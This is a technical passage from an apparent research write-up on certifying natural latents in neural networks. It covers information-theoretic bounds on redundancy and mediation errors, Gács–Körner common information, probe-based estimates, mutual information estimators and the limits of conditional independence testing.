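A small error in bits can be meaningless for a rarely active feature. If a feature is active on 0.1% of inputs, its entropy is only 0.011 bits, so it would pass a threshold of 0.05 bits even if the observables contained no information about it. A predictor that always outputs "inactive" is 99.9% accurate, and from that accuracy Fano's inequality gives a bound of 0.011 bits, which is the feature's entire entropy.

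Dividing the error by H(Λ) fixes this. The ratio is the share of the latent's information that the observable does not supply, and it equals 1 for a predictor that always predicts "inactive". For example, a detector that catches 90% of the active cases and is right 90% of the times it fires has 99.98% accuracy, but its output still leaves 17% of the feature's entropy.

Certifying a ratio takes more data. The Hoeffding margin of 0.039 bits is more than three times the entropy of this feature, so it is too wide to certify any ratio. If the researcher knows how often the feature is active, clipping at 0.0001 and using the Bernstein margin would certify a ratio of 37% for the detector with 100,000 samples and 21% with a million. Balancing the dataset so that the feature is active half the time makes the experiment easier, but it changes the distribution and therefore the H(Λ|X1) being measured.

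The same problem arises when searching for latents. The forum post *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* points out that the two redundancy errors add up to 2H(Λ) − I(X1;Λ) − I(X2;Λ). A search that only minimizes this sum can stop at the constant latent, where the sum is zero. If the search holds H(Λ) fixed, minimizing the sum is the same as maximizing I(X1;Λ) + I(X2;Λ).

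### Why the stochastic error has no such bound

The stochastic redundancy error is a difference of two entropies:

I(Λ;X2|X1) = H(Λ|X1) − H(Λ|X1,X2)

A researcher could train one predictor on X1 and another on both observables, then subtract the second loss from the first. Each loss is too high by an unknown amount, so the difference can be too large or too small.

Suppose X1 and X2 are independent fair coins and Λ records whether they match. X1 alone gives no information about Λ, while the two coins together determine it, so the true error is 1 bit. But logistic regression on the two coins can't represent whether they match, so it does no better than guessing. The loss is therefore 1 bit whether the predictor uses X1 alone or both coins, and the estimated error is zero even though Λ is a bad latent.

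An upper bound on the difference requires a lower bound on H(Λ|X1,X2), which prediction can't provide. But if the researcher constructed Λ by applying a known random rule to X1 and X2, then H(Λ|X1,X2) is the average entropy of the rule's output given X1 and X2, and subtracting it from the first loss gives a valid bound. That would work for a function of the activations with a known amount of noise added, but not for a document's topic or for activations elsewhere in the network. For those, the log loss from X1 alone is still an upper bound on the stochastic error, because the deterministic error is never smaller than the stochastic error, though this bound may be very loose.

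### The largest redundant variable

Peter Gács and János Körner studied exact redundancy in 1973. They defined the common information of two variables, X1 and X2, as the largest entropy of any W that can be computed from either variable alone, so that W = f(X1) = g(X2).

*From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) gives the example of two camera systems at a road junction that use different labels. One system's "car" may be the other's "sedan" or "SUV", so neither full set of labels is common to both. The finest labelling that both systems can always compute is light vehicle, heavy vehicle or person.

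When X1 and X2 have finitely many values, W comes from a graph with a node for each value of each variable and an edge between any two values that can occur together. W is the label of the connected component that contains the observed values, as *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) describes. Every other exactly redundant latent is a function of W, because pairing it with W gives another redundant latent, and W has the largest entropy a redundant latent can have.

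Common information never exceeds the mutual information I(X1;X2). According to Karakasis and Saad, the two are equal if and only if X1 and X2 are independent given W. This independence is the mediation condition, so an exact natural latent exists if and only if common information equals mutual information.

The definition is very fragile because it depends only on which pairs of values are possible, not on how probable they are. *An information theoretic necessary condition for perfect reconstruction* (2023) gives an example in which X1 takes one of N equally likely values arranged in a ring. X2 usually equals X1, but with probability ε it is the next value round the ring. For any ε above zero, the possible pairs connect all the values into one group, so the only common function is a constant.

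With N = 1024 and ε = 0.001, common information drops from 10 bits to zero, while mutual information drops only to 9.99 bits. Approximate redundancy also hardly changes, since X1, taken as a latent, has a redundancy error of 0.011 bits out of 10.

Gaussian noise has the same effect, since it makes every pair of values possible. The two noisy copies of a signal at σ = 0.01 shared 6.14 bits, but their common information is zero. More generally, under mild conditions, common information is positive only if some function of X1 has a correlation of exactly 1 with some function of X2. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) expresses common information entirely through such functions, so a pair with a correlation of 0.999 contributes nothing. A test on real activations therefore has to use an approximate version of common information.

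### Neural estimates of common information

Salamatian and colleagues developed one approximate version for data compression. They look for the most informative function of X1 whose remaining uncertainty given X2 is below a tolerance δ. This is the deterministic redundancy condition with one error set to zero and the other allowed to reach δ. They noted that the optimization is hard to carry out.

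*Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2022) relaxes the definition differently so that a neural network can learn the common variable. The latent can be random, but its distribution given X1 has to match its distribution given X2. The method trains an encoder for each view and decoders that reconstruct both views. Each encoder outputs a common part and a part specific to its view. The loss penalizes differences between the two views' common parts. It also penalizes information more heavily in the view-specific parts than in the common part, which encourages the network to put whatever the views share in the common part.

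They tested the method on pairs of rendered images with the same object shape, scale and viewing angle but independently chosen colours. The table shows how many bits of information about each factor a classifier could recover from the learned parts.

| Factor | Same in both images? | Entropy (bits) | Recovered from common part | Recovered from separate part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | yes | 3.00 | 2.73 | 0.19 |
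| Shape | yes | 2.00 | 1.98 | 0.37 |
| Angle | yes | 3.91 | 3.83 | 0.19 |
| Floor colour | no | 3.32 | −0.01 | 3.31 |
| Wall colour | no | 3.32 | −0.02 | 3.31 |
| Object colour | no | 3.32 | −0.03 | 3.31 |

Each recovered amount is the entropy minus the log loss on 2000 held-out samples. This gives a lower bound on the information, by the same argument as the log loss bound. The slightly negative values mean the classifier overfitted and predicted worse than the base rates would. By this measure, the common part leaves at most 0.27 bits of uncertainty about scale and 0.02 bits about shape, before allowing for sampling error.

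On a second dataset of simple shapes, the common part yielded only 2.88 of the 5.32 bits about orientation. Some of that information can't be recovered, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

The method's own measure of the common part's size is less reliable. It gave 15.0 bits for the rendered images, although the shared factors have only 8.9 bits of entropy. Kleinman and colleagues acknowledge that this number is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true common information. Such a network is useful for finding candidate latents, but a researcher should still certify each one with a fresh predictor and held-out data. Karakasis and Saad add that sufficiently flexible functions can make two views agree on the training samples even if the views share nothing, which is another reason to hold data back.

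### Redundancy inside trained networks

Label information is often highly redundant across a layer's neurons. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a network's activations, on random subsets of neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, an image network trained on ImageNet. On the ten-class CIFAR10 dataset, probes using a random 20% of the neurons came within 5% of the whole layer's accuracy. The effect was weaker in narrow layers.

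A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer has 1024 neurons, and each activation is 0.2 times a label of +1 or −1, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single neuron predicts the label poorly, but averaging a random 20% of them identifies it with an error rate of about 0.2%. In a layer of 64 such neurons, averaging 20% of them gives an error rate of about 24%, compared with 5% for the whole layer.

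Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee a small redundancy error in bits. If two non-overlapping fifths of a layer each predicted a ten-class label with 90% accuracy, Fano's inequality would guarantee only that the redundancy error is at most 0.79 bits, or 24% of the label's entropy.

Language models show the same pattern. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) ranked the 352,256 feed-forward neurons of Llama2-7B by how well they indicated a language skill and divided them into 5504 sets of 64. Probe accuracy fell only gradually down the ranking, and even the lowest-ranked neurons beat the random baseline. This comes closer to testing redundancy than using random subsets does, because the sets don't overlap.

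Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* that small random subsets of neurons could help distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. About ten neurons chosen for the task were enough for a working probe, and chosen subsets did better than random ones, so the information was widespread but unevenly distributed.

There is some disagreement about why text embeddings tolerate losing dimensions. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) removed a random half of the dimensions from the embeddings of six text encoders, and performance fell by less than 10% on average across 26 retrieval and classification tasks. They doubt that redundancy explains this, because the correlation between dimensions did not predict how well an encoder tolerated the removal.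 They point instead to dimensions that slightly harm performance, which made up 430 of the 1024 in one encoder.

Their correlation test doesn't rule out the kind of redundancy that matters for natural latents, because weakly correlated dimensions can still encode the same label many times over. In the simple model above, any two neurons have a correlation of only 0.04, yet a random half of the layer identifies the label with about three errors in a million.

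The evidence is strongest for latents with few bits. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) reports that one encoder's accuracy at classifying texts stayed nearly flat down to 256 dimensions, while its ability to retrieve particular texts was already declining at 1024. A broad category can be present in every part of a layer even when the details that distinguish one text from another are not. All these experiments also divide up neurons within a layer, and a label that is redundant across neurons may not be redundant across two patches or two paragraphs.

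### What a probe finds and what a network uses

A common objection to probes is that they can extract information the network never uses. A powerful enough probe might also learn the task instead of decoding an answer the network had already computed. Researchers often check for this second problem by also training the probe on arbitrary labels and measuring how much better it does on the real ones. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that linear probes were more selective by this measure than small neural network probes, although the latter were more accurate at recovering a word's base form.

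The objection doesn't affect the redundancy condition. H(Λ|X1) is the uncertainty about Λ that remains for an ideal observer who knows X1, and the theorem of Wentworth and Lorell doesn't require the network to use the information. The more powerful predictor is therefore the better choice if it has a lower held-out loss, which it can't achieve by memorizing the training set.

Redundancy in the input data affects what a researcher may conclude about the network. If two patches of an image each reveal the time of day, a probe will find the time of day redundant in any layer that preserves enough of the image, perhaps even an untrained one.

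Finding out what a network uses requires intervening on it. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes six neurons that help a model predict a word beginning with a vowel after "an". The researchers switched off every combination of the six, with most other neurons in the same layers already off. Of the five pairs containing one particular neuron, four kept the model's predictions fairly close to the original. The neurons can partly substitute for one another, but this doesn't bound H(Λ|Xi) for any latent.

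The reverse mistake is also possible. When Takeshita and colleagues removed half of the final activations of Llama 3.1 8B, its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 76% to about 1%. They also deleted the matching output weights but left the rest of the model unchanged. The model therefore relied on the missing half, but a new predictor trained on the remaining half might still have recovered much of the same information.

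## Testing mediation as conditional independence

The mediation error, like the stochastic redundancy error, is a difference between two entropies:

I(X1;X2|Λ) = H(X2|Λ) − H(X2|X1,Λ)

Subtracting one predictor's log loss from another's can make the error look too small. If a predictor that sees both Λ and X1 fails to learn to use X1, it does no better than one that sees only Λ, and the estimated error is zero however strongly the observables depend on each other given Λ. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) recommends a difference of this kind for estimating mutual information in practice, but points out that it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

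To certify a small mediation error, a researcher needs an upper bound on I(X1;X2|Λ), and therefore a lower bound on H(X2|X1,Λ). Such a lower bound guarantees that no predictor of X2 from X1 and Λ can have an expected log loss below it. Most estimators search for dependence, so they can't provide this guarantee.

### How the estimators work

**Nearest-neighbour estimators** replace fixed bins with distances that adapt to the data. The best known is KSG, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, which *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) sets out. For each sample, KSG finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two samples is the larger of their distances in X1 and in X2. It then counts the samples within that distance in X1 alone, m1, and in X2 alone, m2. The estimate in nats is

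ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(m1 + 1) + ψ(m2 + 1)]

where N is the number of samples and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm. If the observables are independent, samples that are close in X1 are usually far apart in X2, so the joint neighbours are distant, the counts are large and the estimate is near zero.

**Classifier-based estimators** compare real pairs with shuffled ones, in which X1 and X2 come from different samples. A classifier learns to tell the two kinds apart. With equal numbers of each, its odds that a pair is real estimate the ratio p(x1,x2)/(p(x1)p(x2)), and the average log of that ratio over real pairs is the mutual information. MINE, a neural version, instead trains a scoring function T, called a critic, to maximize

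average of T over real pairs − log(average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

With unlimited data, this quantity never exceeds the mutual information, whichever T the researcher uses. But the second average can depend on rare pairs that a limited sample doesn't contain.

**Contrastive estimators** such as InfoNCE give the critic a batch of N real pairs and train it to pick each x1's own x2 from the N candidates. The estimate is log N minus the critic's log loss. Random guessing gives zero and perfect matching gives log N, so the estimate cannot exceed 7 bits with a batch of 128.

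All of these measure unconditional mutual information. For a discrete Λ, the researcher can run them separately on the samples for each value of Λ and average the results. The shuffled pairs must share a value of Λ, because otherwise the estimate includes dependence that Λ already explains. *CCMI* (2019) uses classifiers to estimate conditional mutual information but leaves the calculation of p-values to future work.

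### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* that no estimator was best in every test. In one test, they paired images of the same class so that the images shared up to 2.3 nats (3.3 bits) of information, then used a trained network to reduce each image to 16 numbers. KSG, a nearest-neighbour method, was accurate to within 0.01 nats. WKL, another nearest-neighbour method, had an error equal to the true value at every level, the same as an estimator that always returned zero. MINDE-J, which uses diffusion models, was off by 4.06 nats when the true value was zero.

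On those data, a mediation test using WKL would probably pass the constant latent, and one using MINDE-J would reject a perfect mediator. Someone who didn't already know the right answer couldn't detect either error.

Even the better methods have trouble with dependence that is spread thinly across many dimensions. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, tested InfoNCE on pairs of 500-dimensional vectors that shared 4 bits. A few hundred samples were enough when 10 hidden dimensions carried those bits, but when 500 dimensions carried them, at 0.008 bits each, the estimate stayed far below 4 bits even with about 100,000 samples. This is worrying for mediation because a latent that captures the obvious common factors could leave this kind of dependence behind.

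Abdelaleem and colleagues sensibly repeat the mutual information estimate on smaller subsets of the data, extrapolate to an infinite sample, and report failure if the trend isn't close to a straight line. On pairs of noisy digit images that shared only the digit, this gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, compared with a true value of 3.32. But they stop training when the held-out estimate peaks and report the estimate from the training data at that point, so the result isn't guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound.

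*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) modifies InfoNCE and reports low bias and variance on Gaussian data, digits and text embeddings. Its tests cover mutual information from 2 to 10 bits, but a useful mediation certificate might need to show that the error is below 0.1. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the KSG estimator only up to about 20 dimensions. It also warns that a low estimate from a lower-bound method doesn't show that mutual information is low.

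### A cap on lower bounds, and none on the true error

Better estimators can't remove all of these problems. McAllester and Stratos considered methods that compute a lower bound on mutual information from N samples and are right at least 99% of the time for every distribution. They proved that, for N of at least 50, such a bound will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats, which is about 38 bits for 50,000 samples.

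The proof relies on values too rare to repeat in N samples. Samples from a distribution spread over an enormous number of values would look the same as samples from one with only a few times N² values, because the second distribution's rare values would almost never repeat either. The second distribution has an entropy of roughly 2 ln N at most, and a valid lower bound on entropy computed from the samples can't exceed that.

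This cap limits how large a failure of mediation a researcher can demonstrate, which is rarely a problem. A variant of the argument, derived here, applies to upper bounds and is a more serious problem. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so the constant latent mediates perfectly. Now suppose a second distribution consists of 10¹² pairs drawn from the first, all equally likely. In the second distribution X1 determines X2, so they share 40 bits of information. A sample of 50,000 pairs from it contains a repeat only about 0.1% of the time, and without repeats it cannot be distinguished from a sample of the first. A method whose upper bounds are valid for the second distribution must therefore nearly always give at least 40 bits for the first, where the true error is zero.

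Replacing 10¹² with larger numbers raises the mediation error from 40 bits without limit. So no method can put a finite upper bound on the mediation error between continuous activations without assuming something about their distribution. Making Λ discrete doesn't help, since the same construction works within each value of Λ.

### When the latent is continuous

Many researchers would instead test mediation statistically, with the null hypothesis that X1 and X2 are independent given Λ. A valid test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time, and its power is the probability that it rejects a false one.

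Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved a limit on such tests that applies when Λ is continuous and has a joint density with the other variables. A test that is valid at 5% for every conditionally independent distribution has at most 5% power against any other distribution, so it does no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

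*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with an example where X1 and X2 each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of Λ plus independent noise. Λ mediates perfectly, but unless you check that digit, X1 and X2 look strongly dependent and Λ looks irrelevant. Every real failure of mediation has a lookalike of this sort in which mediation holds, so a test that must not reject mediation for the lookalike can't reject it for the real failure.

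Shah and Peters require one sample size to work for all distributions. Many familiar tests meet only a weaker requirement, that the false rejection rate for each distribution settles to 5% or below as the sample grows, perhaps at very different speeds. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proves that even this requirement rules out a test that eventually detects every dependence. But it does allow a test whose rejection rate under every alternative exceeds its false rejection rate by some amount.

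He et al. found that the failures seen in practice have a more ordinary cause, which is error in the regressions. Common tests first predict X1 and X2 from Λ, then check whether the residuals are dependent. Suppose X1 and X2 are each Λ plus independent noise, Λ and both noise terms have variance 1, and both regressions use a coefficient of 0.9 instead of 1. Each residual then contains a tenth of Λ, so the residuals have a correlation of about 0.01. With 100,000 samples that is three standard errors from zero, so the test would reject a perfect mediator. The test that Shah and Peters propose avoids this if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/N.

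This limit does not apply when Λ is discrete. The researcher groups the samples by their value of Λ and shuffles X1 within each group, which destroys any remaining dependence but changes nothing else. If the real data show more dependence than 95% of the shuffled copies, the test rejects conditional independence. Sutherland proves that a valid test with discrete conditioning can detect any dependence given enough samples. Requiring a discrete Λ loses little, because a finite deterministic redundancy error already requires one.

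### Nearly independent and exactly independent

Failing to reject independence doesn't show that two variables are independent. Suppose two activations always have the same magnitude, which takes one of 16 equally likely values, but their signs are random and independent. They share 4 bits of information, yet their correlation is zero, so a test based on correlation would usually miss the dependence.

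More data creates the opposite problem, because with enough of it, a good test of exact independence will reject every latent that is only approximately natural. With 10 bins for each observable, 10 latent values and 10,000 samples, a standard test of independence would reject a latent with a mediation error of 0.01 bits about 94% of the time. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem still applies when the error is that small.

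Applying the theorem requires a test that accepts small errors and rejects large ones. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) shows how many more samples this kind of test needs for a related problem, deciding whether an unknown distribution over n values matches a known one. Distinguishing an exact match from a clear mismatch takes about √n samples. If the test must also accept near matches, with the acceptance and rejection thresholds differing by a factor of two, it takes about n/log n. For a million values, ignoring constants, the number of samples rises from 1000 to about 72,000.

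*Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information* (Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel, 2025) studies how to distinguish an error of zero from one of at least ε, where the error is measured as conditional mutual information. When all three variables have d values, about d^(7/4)/ε samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 100, d^(7/4) is about 3200, while learning the whole joint distribution takes on the order of d³, or a million, samples. The test may give either answer when the error is between zero and ε, so it can reject a latent whose error is small enough for the theorem.

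The table shows what a researcher can do in each setting without further assumptions about the distribution.

| Goal | Continuous Λ and activations | Discrete Λ, continuous activations | All variables discrete, few values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show that Λ fails to mediate | No | Yes | Yes |
| Certify a small mediation error | No | No | Yes |

### Small alphabets

When all three variables have few values, enough samples for each value of Λ will give an accurate estimate of the error. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives a formula that works for any distribution over a known number of values. For two ten-valued variables, it requires about 7 million samples to estimate the mutual information to within 0.1 bits at 95% confidence. A latent with ten equally common values would need roughly that many for each value, or 70 million in all.

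An upper bound alone is cheaper. The following derivation writes the error as four entropies:

I(X1;X2|Λ) = H(X1,Λ) + H(X2,Λ) − H(X1,X2,Λ) − H(Λ)

Plug-in entropy estimates are too low on average. For the two terms with a minus sign, this raises the estimated error, which is safe. For the two terms with a plus sign, the average shortfall is at most log₂(1 + (m − 1)/N), where m is the number of possible combinations of values in the term and N is the number of samples. With ten values for each variable and a million samples, this bound is 0.00014 bits per term.

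Chance variation is the larger concern. Changing one sample moves each plug-in entropy by at most (log₂ N + 1.45)/N bits. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to other functions of independent samples, then gives a margin of

4(log₂ N + 1.45) × √(ln(1/δ)/(2N))

At 95% confidence, this is 0.28 bits for 100,000 samples and 0.10 bits for a million. So the certificate for a perfect mediator would be about 0.1 bits with a million samples.

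With more bins the certificate remains valid but soon becomes useless, because the plug-in bias makes even a perfect mediator appear to have a large error. The certificate also covers only the binned observables. By the direction rule, binning can hide dependence, so the error between the raw activations could be much larger.

### Known Gaussian noise

Adding independent noise of known size rules out the case of 10¹² isolated pairs, because the noise spreads each pair over a region. Let A1 be the clean activations at the first place and X1 = A1 + Z1, where Z1 is Gaussian noise of scale σ in every coordinate. Assume that Z1 is jointly independent of A1, X2 and Λ, so the researcher can't compute Λ from the noisy activations.

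X2 can then tell an observer about X1 only through A1, so

I(X1;X2|Λ) ≤ I(X1;A1|Λ) = h(X1|Λ) − h(Z1)

Here h is differential entropy, which is entropy for continuous variables. Once A1 is known, the only uncertainty left in X1 comes from its noise, which gives the term h(Z1). The noise also provides the missing lower bound, because no predictor of X1 can eliminate the uncertainty it adds.

Among all distributions with a given covariance, the Gaussian has the largest differential entropy. If Σ is the covariance of the clean activations within one value of Λ, the noisy activations have covariance Σ + σ²I, where I is the identity matrix. Substituting the Gaussian formula for both entropies gives

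I(X1;X2|Λ) ≤ average over Λ of ½ log₂ det(I + Σ/σ²)

Goldfeld and Polyanskiy compare a noisy layer to a channel with Gaussian noise. In this analogy, the formula bounds all the information the channel could carry once Λ is known, whether or not it concerns X2.

That makes the bound loose. If one neuron still varies by 10σ within a value of Λ, it contributes ½ log₂ 101, or 3.3 bits, even if the variation is private to the first place and the true error is zero. A hundred such neurons, if uncorrelated, contribute 333 bits. To certify an error of at most 0.1 bits, Λ has to explain a single neuron's activation to within 0.39σ, or each of a hundred equal and uncorrelated neurons to within about 0.04σ. A mediator only needs to explain what the two places share, but this bound is small only when Λ explains nearly all the variation at one of them.

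The researcher can apply the bound at either place and keep the smaller result. A trained density model q(x1|λ) can also replace the Gaussian, because its average −log q is an upper bound on h(X1|Λ), by the same argument as for the log loss bound. This helps when the activations for a given value of Λ form clusters, but it can't remove private variation. Estimating either version from samples also requires some limit on the activations, since a rare enormous value could change the covariance without appearing in the sample. ReLU outputs have no built-in limit, unlike tanh outputs.

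### Redrawing the noise

Known noise also makes an exact test, called a conditional randomization test, possible when Λ is continuous. If the researcher knows the distribution of X1 given Λ, the test accounts for any dependence of X1 on Λ, even on Λ's thirtieth decimal place.

Suppose Λ is the full clean activation vector A1. The researcher measures how well X1 and Λ together predict X2, using any score, then replaces X1 with A1 plus freshly drawn noise and measures again. Repeating the replacement 999 times gives 1000 scores, including the original. If Λ mediates, the original score is equally likely to have any rank, so rejecting mediation when the original score is in the top 50 gives a false rejection rate of 5% at any sample size.

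Full clean activations are not an interesting latent, but they are a good check on the Gaussian bound. If a network runs with noise added at the first place, a later layer may carry that noise to the second place, which violates the assumption that Z1 is independent of X2. Redrawing the noise can detect this.

If a latent leaves out part of A1, the distribution of X1 given Λ includes variation that nobody knows how to redraw, so redrawing only the noise would make the test invalid. Like every test of exact independence, this one will also miss a real dependence if it uses a weak score.

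### Models with explicit probabilities

A language model gives the probability of each token as it generates text, so a researcher can calculate the exact probability of the model producing a passage. The researcher can then compute an upper bound without binning values or adding noise.

Suppose a researcher puts a topic λ in the prompt, and the model writes a passage x1 and then a passage x2. The mediation error of the topic is the average of log p(x2|x1,λ) − log p(x2|λ), where p is the model's probability. The researcher can get the first term directly from the model, but not the second, which would require summing over every passage the model could have written first.

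Any other model q(x2|λ) can take its place. Adding and subtracting log q gives

I(X1;X2|Λ) = average of [log p(x2|x1,λ) − log q(x2|λ)] − D(p(x2|λ)||q(x2|λ))

where D is the KL divergence averaged over λ. It can't be negative, so the first average is an upper bound for any q. A bad q makes the error look too large, and so this bound errs in the same safe direction as a redundancy test. The averages have to run over text that the model itself generates, because p is then the true distribution.

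Often Λ will be a label that the researcher computes from the finished text, such as its language or sentiment. The model doesn't directly give p(x2|x1,λ) in that case, but the redundancy test fills the gap. Learning a label can remove at most H(Λ|X1) bits of uncertainty about x2 from someone who already knows x1, so

I(X1;X2|Λ) ≤ average of [log p(x2|x1) − log q(x2|λ)] + log loss of predicting Λ from X1

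A label that already has a small certified redundancy error therefore costs little extra here.

The bound is loose because q predicts less well than the ideal predictor. If x2 has 100 tokens and q is worse by 0.05 bits per token, the bound is 5 bits too high. The researcher must also fix q in advance and allow for sampling error. Mixing a little uniform probability into q limits how much any single passage can raise the average. Very negative terms can be replaced with a fixed floor, which can only raise the average and so keeps the upper bound valid.

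By the direction rule, a bound on the two passages also applies to the activations if the network reads each passage separately, but not if it reads them in sequence, because the activations over x2 then depend directly on x1. The bound also doesn't cover human writing, because nobody knows the true probabilities of human text. Within those limits, this route seems the most promising of the three, since it can handle long passages and a better q always helps.

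### Usable information

Another option is to replace mutual information with usable information, which *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) defines relative to a chosen family of predictors. The usable information that X1 provides about X2 is the lowest log loss the family can achieve when predicting X2 without X1, minus the lowest it can achieve with X1. To test mediation, both predictors would also take Λ as input.

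This difference is much easier to estimate. If a predictor misses a complicated dependence that no other predictor in the family could find, the miss no longer causes an error. For a simple family such as logistic regression, training gets close to the best member, and with enough samples the measured losses are close to the true ones.

The disadvantage is that usable information violates the data processing inequality. For example, logistic regression can't tell whether two coins match, but a processing step that computes the answer raises the usable information from zero to one bit.

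Wentworth and Lorell's proof depends on rules of this kind, and an example constructed here shows that its conclusion can fail without them. Let X2 be two fair coins, let X1 record whether they match, and let Λ′ = X1. Let the predictive family use its inputs in any way but predict each coin in X2 separately, much as many probes predict each neuron separately. X1 doesn't help predict either coin individually, so the constant latent has a usable mediation error of zero. Λ′ is perfectly redundant, because X1 and X2 each determine it. The theorem would then imply that the constant latent determines Λ′, which is false because Λ′ is a fair coin flip.

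The true mediation error is 1 bit. A family that predicts the second coin after seeing the first, or X1 from X2, would reveal this error. A version of the theorem for usable information would need conditions on the family to rule out such cases. Without them, a small usable error describes what certain predictors can do, but we can't use it in the inequality.

### Looking for triples

Wentworth and Lorell's shortcut for finding stochastic natural latents is to search a dataset for triples of variables in which each variable mediates between the other two. The candidate latent is one of the recorded variables, so the shortcut avoids searching over all possible conditional distributions.

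This is easy for a table of variables with a few values each. The same calculation works for every triple, and the small-alphabet certificate applies to all three errors. But 1000 variables make 166 million triples, and certifying all of them together at 95% confidence raises the margin for a million samples from 0.10 to 0.29 bits. A second sample would help, since the researcher could search for the best few triples in one sample and certify only those in the other.

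Many triples pass the test trivially. Three independent variables have zero error, and three features that are each active on 0.1% of inputs can't have an error above 0.011 bits. The search therefore has to require that the variables share a reasonable amount of information.

It can also miss good candidates. Suppose three precise thermometers in the same room have independent Gaussian errors of the same size. Averaging two readings gives a better estimate of the temperature than one does, so each thermometer still provides about 0.21 bits of information about another once the third is known. Using better thermometers doesn't reduce this amount, because all three errors shrink together. The amount is smaller for three noisy copies of a yes-or-no fact, at about 0.04 bits for each condition if each copy is wrong 1% of the time.

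The shortcut mostly disappears for neural activations. Each variable is conditioned on in turn, so if the variables are continuous neurons, the result of Shah and Peters applies to all three conditions. A deterministic test conditions only on a discrete Λ and can check redundancy by prediction, whereas the triple test needs three upper bounds on conditional mutual information. Binning the neurons makes the calculation possible, but it can raise or lower the stochastic redundancy errors. A triple that passes is therefore a natural latent of the bins and only a candidate for the activations.

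## What a small measured error guarantees

Suppose Alice's latent Λ′ is a label with 1 bit of entropy, and a researcher has certified that each observable leaves at most 0.14 bits of it uncertain. By Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, the uncertainty about the label given any mediator Λ is then at most 0.28 bits plus Λ's mediation error. If that error is 0.1 bits, at most 0.38 bits are uncertain, so Λ must contain at least 0.62 bits of information about the label. If the error is 0.72 bits or more, the bound is uninformative because the label has only 1 bit of entropy.

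If one variable has low conditional entropy given another, then some function of the second equals the first with high probability. A footnote in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves this open, but it can be proved. A distribution whose most likely value has probability p has an entropy of at least 2(1 − p) bits, so the best guess is wrong with a probability of at most half the conditional entropy in bits. Someone who knows Λ in the example above could therefore guess the label correctly at least 81% of the time. For Carol's coin, the guarantee of 0.12 bits means that someone who knows the bias can guess the median correctly at least 94% of the time.

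### What stochastic errors give directly

Those conclusions need only the deterministic redundancy errors of Λ′ and the mediation error of Λ. Stochastic redundancy errors give a weaker guarantee, derived here in much the same way as the central theorem. Assume that Alice's latent Λ′ and Bob's latent Λ are independent given the observables, so that any noise in them is private. By the chain rule,

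I(Λ′;X1,X2|Λ) = I(Λ′;X1|Λ) + I(Λ′;X2|X1,Λ)

I(Λ′;X1|Λ) is at most I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|X2), and I(Λ′;X2|X1,Λ) is at most I(Λ′;X2|X1). So once Bob's latent Λ is known, the observables can provide only a little more information about Alice's latent Λ′, at most Bob's mediation error plus Alice's two stochastic redundancy errors.

If Alice's latent is the exact bias of Carol's coin, the central theorem gives no guarantee, because the deterministic error is infinite. But the bias carries 4.9 bits of information about the two batches of flips, and its stochastic errors are half a bit each, so any exact mediator Bob uses must share at least 3.9 bits with the bias.

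A small stochastic error doesn't guarantee a definite value that both agents could work out, because private noise doesn't affect stochastic errors. If someone finds a promising triple of noisy variables and wants such a value to attach a word to, they need a further theorem that turns a stochastic natural latent into a deterministic one.

### A proof, a flaw and a second proof

In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published a two-step proof that if a stochastic natural latent has errors of at most ε, there is a deterministic one with errors of at most 9ε.

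The first step was resampling, which means discarding the latent's value and drawing a new one based on only one observable. If the new value is drawn from P[Λ|X2], it can depend on X1 only through X2, so one redundancy condition holds exactly. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) argued that the error in the other redundancy condition could grow by at most a constant factor.

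Wentworth and Lorell then considered latents that satisfy this condition exactly and whose other errors can't both be reduced. They showed that if two values of such a latent are possible for the same value of X2, both imply the same distribution for X1, so merging them doesn't increase any error. After all such mergers, each value of X2 allows only one value of the latent, so the latent is a function of X2.

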